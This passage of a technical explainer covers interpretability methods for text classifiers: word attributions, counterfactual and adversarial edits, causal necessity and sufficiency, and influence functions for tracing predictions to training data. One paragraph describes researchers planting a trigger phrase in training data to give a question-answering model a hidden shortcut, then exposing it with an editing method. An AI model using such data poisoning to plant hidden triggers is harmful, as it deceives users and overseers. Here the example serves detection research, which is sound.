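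Some methods search for a good highlight directly instead of scoring words first. In the main experiments by Hase and colleagues, a search that tried random highlights and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, gradually adjust how much of each word to keep until the kept part supports the label and the rest does not. They replace words with padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equal in length, because models learn during training to ignore it. Their method also favours connected phrases, so "good" is less likely to appear without the "not" before it. But a highlight chosen to do well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency needs some other test, because a successful search guarantees good values on both.

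### Whether sufficiency identifies useful highlights

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) examined what the sufficiency drop measures. They fine-tuned four small language models, including BERT and the newer ModernBERT, using six datasets with highlights based on human annotations. They also trained versions that gave more attention to the highlighted words. If a small drop meant that a highlight was informative, models should do well on texts with small drops or improve on them when trained to attend to the highlights.

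The results were mostly the opposite. Predictions tended to be correct more often for texts with the largest drops than for those with the smallest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure captures the effect of the surrounding words more than the value of the highlight, and they rename it "contextual impact". Part of the pattern may arise because they measured the probability of the correct label, which starts high when the model is right and so has further to fall.

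The drops for the same human highlights were also generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT. A small drop therefore shows that a model can reach its prediction from the highlight alone, but not that the highlight would help a person or improve the model.

### Words, pairs and spans

Single words are a poor way to explain a comparison between two texts. If a classifier decides that evidence supports a claim, the reader may need to know which phrase in the evidence it matched to which phrase in the claim. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared highlights of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, with one part of each pair taken from each text. They tested two models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They scored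 the highlights using Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, or versions of these adapted to pairs, which gave 12 combinations of dataset, model and technique for each type of highlight.

An algorithm built the spans by grouping tokens that interacted strongly and averaging the scores within each group. A pair of spans contains more tokens than a single-token highlight, so Sun and colleagues matched the number of tokens before testing.

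Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 combinations and token pairs in the other five. Span pairs never came first, probably because they include connecting words that have little effect on the prediction. When the number of tokens is fixed, those words take the place of more influential ones. Sun and colleagues report that span pairs were best on sufficiency in seven combinations. This result is less certain because higher values are better under their formula, but they mark lower values as better on their graphs.

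Span pairs matched human highlights more closely than token pairs did. With BERT and attention weights on SNLI, span pairs scored 57.4 out of 100 for agreement with the pairs people had marked, compared with 37.0 for token pairs and 33.8 for random spans. The evidence is much weaker when the score counts only individual tokens, where span pairs scored 78.3 in the same setting, single tokens 77.6 and random choices about 76 to 77. On FEVER, single tokens agreed with people less than random tokens did.

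So the highlights that most affected the prediction were not the ones that most resembled human choices. The two results differ partly because people mark phrases that make sense together, which comprehensiveness does not measure.

Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's outputs, with the highlights marked in the text. Span pairs helped most in the majority of combinations, raising F1, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. The largest gain, 8.3 points, came from single tokens. No people took part in this test, so it shows only that the highlights contained usable information about the model.

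### Large language models

Users of a large language model's API often see only its written answer, without a probability. *CafGa*, a tool by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), therefore requests ten answers for each altered text and uses the share that give the label in question in place of the probability. It then applies Kernel SHAP.

The standard limit in the SHAP software is 2n + 2,048 altered texts, so scoring each word of a 100-word text could take 22,480 calls. Scoring each sentence of an eight-sentence text would take at most 2,560 calls, because there are only 256 possible subsets. Boyle and colleagues therefore let users score sentences first and then split the important ones into phrases. In their example, GPT-4o mini, now an old model, advised against a restaurant for a customer who disliked raw meat. Scoring the sentences identified the relevant passages, and splitting those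 passages identified "steak tartare" and "only dish". The tool's fidelity score, based on how quickly the answer changes as top-scoring segments are removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Four experts preferred these hand-divided explanations to two automatic alternatives in 64% of comparisons, but the sample is small. People may also divide a text around the reasons they already expect, so the tool displays the fidelity test beside the scores.

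Good results on such tests don't guarantee that highlights answer the user's question. In experiments that gave language models extra passages, Sun found that word highlights could score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether the model had used those passages.

### A procedure for scoring a text

No method wins on every measure, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and move on when it shows signs of failing.

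1. Delete each word in turn, then remove all of them at once. If the separate falls add up to much more or less than the total fall, the words interact and deletion alone is unreliable. Use integrated gradients if the model's gradients are available and Kernel SHAP if not. Cost matters here too: the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* reports that explaining 500 long texts took 2.5 hours with LIME and 11 hours with integrated gradients.

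2. For a BERT-type classifier, use mask tokens in place of missing words and as the baseline for integrated gradients. With a model behind an API, cut the words out. Rescore the top few words with a second kind of removal, and treat a word as uncertain if its score changes a lot.

3. Score sentences first if the text is long or each call is expensive, then divide the highest-scoring sentences into phrases. For a task that compares two texts, use span pairs to show readers what the classifier may have matched, and single words to find what most affects the prediction.

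4. Measure comprehensiveness and the sufficiency drop for the chosen highlight, and compare them with the values for several random highlights of the same length. If the chosen highlight does no better, don't show it as an explanation.

5. Record the model version, the label and its probability, and whether the scores explain the probability or the score behind it. Keep the method, the type of removal, the number of samples or steps and the random seed as well. Save the scores of all the words, including negative ones, because a later edit may change a word that the highlight left out.

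## Editing the input with counterfactual and adversarial examples

Deleting "unpredictable" from "best unpredictable comedy" leaves the toy classifier's label positive, but replacing it with "predictable" may turn the label negative. Edits can show how the classifier responds to new words, while attribution scores cover only the original words.

The toy needs a few more weights before it can process such edits. Suppose that "worst", which had no weight until now, has a weight of −2.0, and that "predictable" has a weight of −1.0. "Finest" never occurred in the training data, so its weight is 0. Changing one word at a time gives these results:

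| Text | Score | P(positive) | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best unpredictable comedy | 1.8 | 0.858 | positive | positive |
| finest unpredictable comedy | −0.2 | 0.450 | negative | positive |
| worst unpredictable comedy | −2.2 | 0.100 | negative | negative |
| best predictable comedy | −0.2 | 0.450 | negative | debatable |

The "finest" edit is adversarial and the "worst" edit is a counterfactual. The "predictable" edit is harder to categorize because people could disagree about whether "best predictable comedy" is a compliment. The classifier gives it the same score as the "finest" edit, so someone has to read the text to decide which kind of edit it is.

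The toy classifier treats an unknown word like a missing one, so replacing "best" with "finest" gives the same 0.450 as deleting "best". The replacement is still more informative, because it shows that the classifier doesn't recognise a synonym, while the deletion shows only that "best" mattered.

### What to check in an edit

An edit to the input explains a classifier's prediction only if it changes the label that classifier assigns. Researchers report the share of edits that do this as the flip rate. Some use a different model to check whether the label has changed, but this doesn't show whether the edit changed the label from the classifier being explained.

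The edit should also be small, so that readers can see what caused the flip. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the original. The film-review line has seven words, so changing only "best" gives 1/7, or about 0.14.

Classifiers can behave as erratically on garbled text as they do on fragments, so edited text should also be fluent. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model such as GPT-2 predicts the text well. The edited text's perplexity should be compared with the original's, because some texts have high perplexity even before editing.

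A person or a model other than the classifier has to judge whether an edit has changed the true label. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines models as judges of edits that serve as training data, where the true label is supposed to change. It distinguishes judges that also wrote the edits from independent ones. An independent judge seems safer, because a model that misreads a text while editing it may misread it again while judging it.

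Most studies count an edit as a failure if the prediction stays the same. But if the edit changed the true label, it is still worth showing to a user, because it shows that the classifier missed that change.

### Searching for a small edit

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a method that looks for the smallest edit to the input that makes the classifier predict a chosen label. MiCE needs the classifier's gradients and a second model, a version of the language model T5, to act as the editor.

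MiCE first trains its editor to restore missing words. It masks between 20% and 55% of the tokens in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients, and puts the text's label in front as a clue. To explain a new prediction, MiCE masks the text in the same way but puts the opposite label in front, so the editor fills the gaps with words that suit that label.

MiCE keeps the edit small by searching for the lowest share of words it can mask and still flip the classifier's prediction. If masking a given share produces a flip, it tries a smaller share; otherwise, it tries a larger one. The editor generates 15 versions at each of the four search steps. MiCE keeps the three most promising edits and continues from them for up to three rounds, stopping once an edit flips the prediction.

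On 5,000 long film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction of a RoBERTa classifier, a close relative of BERT, and changed 17% to 19% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts with six possible topics, it flipped 99% of the predictions and changed 26% to 27% of the words. The gradients helped keep the edits small. When the editor trained on randomly masked words instead, the average edit to a film review grew from 17% to 26% of the words. The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per film review.

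Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had edited 76 of the reviews to reverse their true labels. The edits were of similar size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. MiCE is designed to change the prediction, whether or not the true label changes. In one case, it changed the prediction for a review from positive to negative by lowering the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10. The text was still overwhelmingly positive, so this edit is adversarial under the stricter definition.

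That edit was part of a pattern. In edits that changed at most 5% of a review, ratings were among the words MiCE removed or inserted most often relative to how common they were. This pointed to the same kind of artifact that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found.

Word-substitution attacks are a simpler alternative. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, describe several, including HotFlip, which dates from 2018. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate what each possible replacement would do, without running the classifier on all of them:

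estimated change in output = (e_new − e_old) · ∇f

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new words, and ∇f is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the old word's embedding. HotFlip tries combinations of the most promising replacements until the label flips. It considers every word in the vocabulary, so the result may be ungrammatical. Two later methods avoid this by using BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. CLOSS ranks the suggestions by gradients and Shapley values, while BAE masks a word and replaces it with one of BERT's suggestions.

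An adversarial attack that is supposed to preserve a sentence's meaning can reverse it by substituting a word that fits the sentence but isn't a synonym. For example, "worst" fits almost anywhere that "best" does, and swapping one for the other can produce a counterfactual by accident. Adversarial examples therefore need their true labels checked as much as counterfactuals do.

### Writing edits with a language model

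In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to make specified kinds of edits to sentences. They used 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with a code for the difference, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". Users can choose a code and mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids" and the negation code, Polyjuice might write "It is not great for kids". A filter removes edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. People judged 76% to 86% of the edits fluent, depending on the task.

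Polyjuice generates its edits without using the classifier. Madsen and colleagues point out that the edits become an explanation only when someone selects those that change the prediction most. The edits also don't reliably change the true label. When Wu and colleagues had people label them, 40% to 63% kept the original label, depending on the task. *TIGTEC* (2023) also objects that Polyjuice has to learn from existing counterfactuals, which many classification tasks don't have.

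Prompting a large language model needs no such training data. The simplest version of FIZLE, a method from 2024, prompts the model for a minimal edit that would change the label. A guided version first prompts it to identify the important words, then to change some of them. McAleese and Keane compared both versions, using GPT-4 Turbo, with three older methods. They used 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, with a BERT classifier fine-tuned on each dataset. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier predicts whether the sentence contains the answer. Similarity is 1 minus a normalised Levenshtein distance, so higher values mean smaller edits.

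| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

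CLOSS flipped the most labels on both datasets, while the language models wrote more natural text. McAleese and Keane suggest that without gradients a language model can't always identify the words the classifier relies on, which would explain the low flip rates on QNLI. It's also possible that some edits changed the correct answer but not the classifier's prediction. The study didn't measure whether the true labels changed, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

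### Using attributions to guide the edit

The guided version of FIZLE has a weakness that attribution could remedy. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, tried it on news articles with Llama 3 8B, a small model. In 64.5% of cases, some of the "important" words that the model named weren't in the article at all. Their own method takes the words from attribution scores instead, in two stages:

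1. ZeroCF scores the input words for a BERT classifier, using LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or plain gradients. It then gives the top-scoring words to a language model and asks for an edit.
2. FitCF runs ZeroCF on a varied sample of other texts and keeps the edits that flip BERT's label. It includes eight or ten of these in the prompt as examples, along with the top-scoring words of the text to edit.

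On film-review sentences, FitCF had flip rates of 89% to 100% across three language models, compared with 87% to 96% for FIZLE, 47% for BAE and 29% for Polyjuice. Flip rates were lower on news topics. With Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of the three models, they were 21.5% for FIZLE and between 39% and 77% for FitCF, depending on the attribution method.

The language model that wrote each final edit also judged whether the label had changed, so these figures don't measure how often BERT changed its label. BERT supplied the attributions and checked the examples in the prompt. The figures are closer to a check of the true label, though not an independent one. Some edits were also far from minimal. With Qwen2.5 32B, FIZLE's edits to news articles had an average distance of 1.14, which means there were more changes than words in the original.

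The attributions helped less than the examples did. When Wang and colleagues ran FitCF without the important words, the flip rate on news fell by 36 points with plain gradients but by only two to five points with the other attribution methods. Halving the number of examples lowered it by 25 to 64 points. They also report that more faithful attributions led to better edits, but they based this on a ranking of only four attribution methods.

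A newer method, *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), tests each edit on the classifier. A language model writes an edit, and a BERT classifier labels it. If the label doesn't flip, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of high-scoring words or its own written criticism of the attempt. The process stops at the first flip because further changes sometimes undid a successful edit.

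With Llama 3.3 70B and written feedback, iFlip flipped 99.6% of labels on long film reviews, compared with 92.4% for simple FIZLE. On news topics the figures were 90.0% and 41.6%, but iFlip's edited articles were less similar to the originals. Their similarity, based here on the meaning of the whole text, was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for FIZLE. Turning an article about sport into one about business usually requires changing more than a few words.

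High-scoring words can help language models find edits, but they weren't clearly better feedback than the classifier's confidence, which shows how close the last attempt came. On news with the same language model, high-scoring words gave flip rates of 85% to 86%, and confidence alone gave 89%. With the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, SHAP words did best at 80%. Wang and colleagues conclude from further tests that pointing to highly attributed words is important for generating valid edits.

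### What edits add to word scores

Edits can expose a model's reliance on wording that doesn't appear in the original text. Ross and colleagues showed this by planting such a fault in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. In 10% of the training data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer, so the model could learn to pick whichever answer was nearest to the phrase. Accuracy on the test questions was 84% with or without the fault. Their editing method, MiCE, inserted wording from the phrase in 17.2% of its edits. Attribution on an ordinary passage would have missed the fault, because the passage wouldn't have contained the phrase.

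Edits can also correct a wrong impression left by the scores. Wu and colleagues suggest showing SHAP scores together with "surprising" edits. An edit is surprising if it changes a low-scoring word but has a large effect, or changes a high-scoring word but has a small effect. In their example, a classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates, one of which is "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" SHAP gave "friend" little importance, but changing it to "woman" flipped the label. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" made no difference, although SHAP had ranked those words highly.

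To test whether people would find such cases themselves, Wu and colleagues gave 13 graduate students the SHAP scores and let them try their own edits, six per text on average. The students then predicted how the classifier would respond to new edits. They were wrong 45% of the time on the surprising ones, barely better than guessing. The high error rate is partly due to the study's design, since those edits were chosen to contradict the scores. But the students had mostly changed high-scoring words in their own edits, which suggests that the scores had led them away from the surprising cases. A system that offers edits should therefore also try changing some low-scoring words.

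Repeating an edit across many texts shows whether a surprising result is a general pattern. Wu and colleagues did this with sentence pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled neutral, meaning that the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second. Adding "not" to the second sentence changed the label to contradiction in about 43% of cases. Replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so in 93%. Researchers also use edits to test rationales, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that the measured benefit of a rationale depended on the editing method.

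### Causal necessity and sufficiency

A single edit shows the effect of only one replacement, and another might have a different effect. Replacing "unpredictable" with "predictable" flips the toy classifier's label, but replacing it with "odd", which has no weight, leaves the label positive at 0.690. Causal necessity and causal sufficiency summarise the effects of many such edits.

Mothilal and colleagues derive both from a theory of what it means for one event to cause another. A feature is a "but-for" cause of a prediction if changing that feature alone would change the prediction. Since this depends on the new value, they ask how often it happens:

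causal necessity = P(label changes, if only this feature changes)

For sufficiency, they keep the feature and change the others:

causal sufficiency = P(label stays the same, if this feature stays and the others change)

Both depend on which changes are allowed. The toy example allows two possible replacements for each word. Besides the replacements already mentioned, "comedy" can become "film" (weight 0) or "drama" (weight −0.3).

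| Word | Replacements | P(positive) after each | Causal necessity | Causal sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | finest, worst | 0.450, 0.100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| unpredictable | odd, predictable | 0.690, 0.450 | 0.5 | 0 |
| comedy | film, drama | 0.818, 0.769 | 0 | 0 |

To calculate the sufficiency of "best", keep it and replace both other words. The four possible texts have these scores:

- best odd film: 0.5
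- best odd drama: 0.2
- best predictable film: −0.5
- best predictable drama: −0.8

Two of the four are still positive, so the sufficiency is 0.5. Without "best", no combination of replacements gives a positive score, so the other two words have a sufficiency of 0.

The measures count only flips, so "comedy" gets zero on both even though it contributes to the score. They also treat adversarial and counterfactual edits alike. Half of the necessity of "best" comes from replacing it with "finest", where the model is wrong to change its prediction. And the numbers depend on the list of replacements. If "predictable" were removed, leaving "odd" as the only replacement for "unpredictable", the necessity of "unpredictable" would fall from 0.5 to 0.

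Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency on tabular data about people's incomes, loans and credit. They used LIME and SHAP to rank the features of 200 cases from each dataset. For necessity, they let a program change only one of the top three features and counted how often it found a counterfactual. For sufficiency, they held that feature constant, let the program change all the others, and measured how far its success rate fell compared with changing everything.

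In the credit data, which had 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero in both the income and credit data. The loan data had one dominant feature, a grade the lender had calculated from several other factors. Changing LIME's top feature, which was nearly always this grade, was almost always enough to produce a single counterfactual.

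Features with high attribution scores were usually more necessary than lower-ranked ones. In a hospital dataset with 222 features, however, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second.

The low values are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they appear, because changing 17 features at once has more effect than changing one, and holding one feature of 20 fixed leaves many ways to change the prediction. The problem would be worse in a long review, where someone could keep "best" and rewrite everything else to get almost any label. For text, causal sufficiency is informative only if changes to the other words are limited, as they are in the toy example.

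### When attributions and counterfactuals are equivalent

Counterfactuals can also produce importance scores of their own. Mothilal and colleagues scored each feature by the share of counterfactuals that changed it. In the credit data, when the program had to find varied counterfactuals, these scores had a correlation of less than 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, and sometimes a negative one. This suggests that the two kinds of explanation capture different things, but Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that they give identical scores under three conditions:

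- The Shapley values compare the input with its counterfactuals instead of with the training data, and they explain the label, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the probability.
- The scores based on counting changes are normalised. If a counterfactual changes c features, each of them gets 1/c.
- Each counterfactual is "maximally sparse", meaning that undoing any of its changes, alone or in combination, restores the original label.

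If we undo the c changes in a maximally sparse counterfactual one at a time, in random order, the first reversal restores the original label and the rest have no effect. Each change is equally likely to be undone first, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/c, which is also its score from counting.

Counting and the Shapley value can differ when the counterfactual isn't sparse. Suppose someone edits the toy's text to "finest odd comedy", which has a score of −1.2. Counting gives "best" and "unpredictable" half the credit each, because both words changed. The Shapley value gives all the credit to "best", because restoring that word always brings back the positive label and restoring "unpredictable" never does. Undoing the unnecessary change leaves "finest unpredictable comedy", for which both methods give "best" a score of 1. On three tabular datasets, Albini and colleagues found that making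 the counterfactuals maximally sparse changed the rankings produced by counting much more than normalising the scores did.

Under the theorem, counting the words that sparse edits change gives the same explanation as calculating Shapley values for the label from the same edits. The two methods are therefore not complementary, and their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

Ordinary attribution scores and edits still complement each other. Scores based on the single edit from "best" to "finest" credit only "best", whereas the Shapley values for the toy classifier's probability also credit the two unchanged words. Neither set of scores shows whether the new word was "finest" or "worst", which determines whether the flip was a mistake.

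For text, the theorem applies most directly to word-for-word replacements, because each new word has an original to restore. A language model that rewrites a whole sentence may leave no such pairs. Even MiCE, which searches for small edits, can't guarantee that every change was necessary. When an edit consists of replacements, anyone who can run the classifier can make the edit maximally sparse by testing every combination of the changes and keeping the smallest one that flips the label. For five replaced words, this takes 30 extra classifier calls. The shortened edit may read less naturally, so its fluency and true label need checking again.

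## Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Lowering the rating in a film review from 7/10 to 4/10 can show that a classifier relies on the number, but not which training texts led it to do so. The direct way to find out is to remove one training text, retrain the classifier and compare the predictions. Repeating this for each of 10,000 training texts means training 10,000 more classifiers. An influence function estimates the effect of each removal using only the existing classifier.

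### Deriving the influence function

The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They start from the loss L(z, θ), which measures how badly a classifier with parameters θ does on a labelled text z. For most classifiers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n training texts.

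Now give one training text z a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the parameters would shift from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is tiny, so is Δ, and the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ already minimised the average loss. Leaving out products of ε and Δ, which are smaller still, gives the shift:

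Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The loss on the test text, whose prediction we want to explain, changes by its own gradient times this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

influence = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The influence is minus the test-loss gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training-loss gradient. Removing a training text takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n and the test loss changes by about −influence/n.

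Suppose a classifier has one parameter and 100 training examples. The test-loss gradient is −0.3, the training-loss gradient is −0.4 and the Hessian is 0.5:

influence = −(−0.3) × (1/0.5) × (−0.4) = −0.24

change in test loss after removal ≈ −(−0.24)/100 = 0.0024

Removing the example raises the test loss slightly, so the example was helpful. If the correct label had a probability of 0.700, removing the example would lower it to about 0.698. If the training-loss gradient were +0.4 instead, the influence would be +0.24, and removing the example would lower the test loss by as much as it raised it in the first case.

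In Koh and Liang's formula, a negative influence means that the training example lowers the test loss. Many later papers reverse the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to text classifiers, defines a positive score to mean that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It also calculates the test loss for the predicted label, so the score explains the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. From here on, a positive score means that the training example supports the prediction.

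### Why a similar example need not be influential

A training text's influence on a prediction depends partly on its label and on how well the classifier already handles it, and similarity to the test text measures neither. The table shows both effects in the toy classifier by comparing three possible training texts with the test text "best unpredictable comedy", which the classifier labels positive. In logistic regression, the loss gradient for each word in a text, and for the bias, is P(positive) − 1 if the text's label is positive and P(positive) if it is negative. The gradient product is the dot product of the two texts' gradients, which amounts to leaving the Hessian out of the influence function.

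| Training text | Label in the training data | Word similarity | Gradient product | Cosine of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best unpredictable comedy | positive | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| comedy | positive | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| best unpredictable comedy | negative | 1.00 | −0.49 | −1.00 |

The identical text with a positive label has little influence because the classifier already gives that label a probability of 0.858, so the gradient is small. The one-word review "comedy" has nearly three times the gradient product because the classifier gives its label a probability of only 0.231 and so learns more from it. The identical text with a negative label has a strong negative influence on the prediction, although a similarity search would rank it joint first.

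Koh and Liang saw the same thing with images. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of 7s made the classifier less confident that a test image was a 7. In another that told dogs from fish, some of the most helpful training images for recognising a fish were of dogs. The Hessian also matters because it measures how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters in each direction. An example has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that the others barely constrain.

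### Cost and fragility

For a classifier with p parameters and n training texts, calculating and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For BERT, the inverse alone would fill about 12 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test text, using products of the Hessian with a vector, which take about as much computation as ordinary gradients. They then multiply the result by each training text's gradient.

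This is still slow for BERT. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) needed about five minutes per test text on a graphics card from 2015, even with only the top five layers. All 1,821 test sentences in their film-review data would have taken six days. Using only the last layer cut the time to less than a hundredth of a second per text, and comparing embeddings instead took 0.2 seconds for the whole test set.

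The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is convex (has a single valley). Logistic regression meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural networks generally don't meet them. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with retraining on a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On images, the accuracy of the estimates varied with the test example. None of these experiments used text.

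Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that much of this mismatch isn't an error. They traced most of it to three differences between the formula and retraining:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may end in a different valley, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current parameters.
- Practical versions of the formula add a "damping" term so that the Hessian has an inverse, which also keeps the parameters close to their current values.
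- Developers often stop training early, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.

Influence functions closely matched what would happen if a training example lost its weight while the classifier's other predictions stayed roughly the same. This makes them suitable for explaining an existing classifier, but it doesn't justify telling a user that the label would have been different if the company had never collected a certain review.

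Retraining is also a noisy standard, because the effect of one example can be hidden by random differences between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effects become measurable when averaged over a very large number of runs. A test of this kind in *LoRIF* (2026) required 2,550 small language models to measure the effect of removing 50 examples.

Adding up individual scores to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples is riskier. Removing many examples can change the parameters a lot, and *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) shows that the small-change approximation then becomes less accurate. Adding a second-order term improved the estimates for linear models.

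### Cheaper substitutes

The gradient product has a simple justification. One step of training on text z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, so the test loss falls by about η times the gradient product. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up this fall over copies of the model saved during training:

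TracIn = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z_test, θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c)

This method needs no Hessian, but it does need checkpoints saved during training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

Relative influence addresses a different problem. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, observed that influence functions tend to return the same outliers and mislabelled examples for many different inputs, because such examples have large gradients and affect the whole model. A developer who is cleaning data may want to see them, but they are poor explanations of a particular prediction. Barshan and colleagues therefore divide each score by a measure of the example's overall effect:

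relative influence = influence of z on z_test / √(influence of z on itself)

In one experiment that retrieved the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images, ordinary influence returned only 4,869 different images, while relative influence returned 26,430. The cosine of the gradients makes a similar correction without the Hessian. In the toy example, it moves the identical positive text back above "comedy".

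Embedding similarity, which takes the least compute, compares the two texts' representations in the classifier's last hidden layer, usually by Euclidean distance. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared all these kinds of methods except TracIn on BERT classifiers. In one test, they removed the 500 top-ranked training examples for a prediction, retrained the classifier and measured how far the probability of the original label fell. Another test used errors in which the classifier wrongly predicted that one sentence followed from another because of their shared words. The researchers checked whether the top-ranked training pair also shared many words.

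| Method | Fall in probability, film reviews | Fall in probability, sentence pairs | Word overlap in the top training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Influence function, last layer | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gradient product | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Relative influence | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Leaving out the Hessian made little difference. Similarity did as well as any method on film reviews. It did worse on sentence pairs, but it found the pairs with shared words, which ordinary influence functions mostly missed. Removing only the top 50 examples had much less effect, and the largest fall for any method was 0.11. A list of five influential examples therefore accounts for very little of a prediction. It is more useful as a sample of the kind of training data that influenced the prediction.

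### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Similarity methods did well in 2021, but newer work shows that their rankings of training examples agree little with those of gradient methods. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods. Between gradients and either embeddings or word overlap, it never exceeded 65%. The test is lenient because it fits a separate weight for each test text, so a method that consistently reverses another's ranking still scores high. The models generated text, and the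 rankings may agree more for simple classifiers.

Disagreement between rankings doesn't establish which one is right. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Under the Influence*, using small language models they trained themselves. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They then took test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

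At best, 86% of the top ten sentences had the property being tested for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, such as a country's capital, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties.

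The Hessian mattered more here than in the BERT comparison. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did best on all four grammatical properties, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest method overall. With normalised gradients, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date, probably because normalisation gives more weight to each word in a short text.

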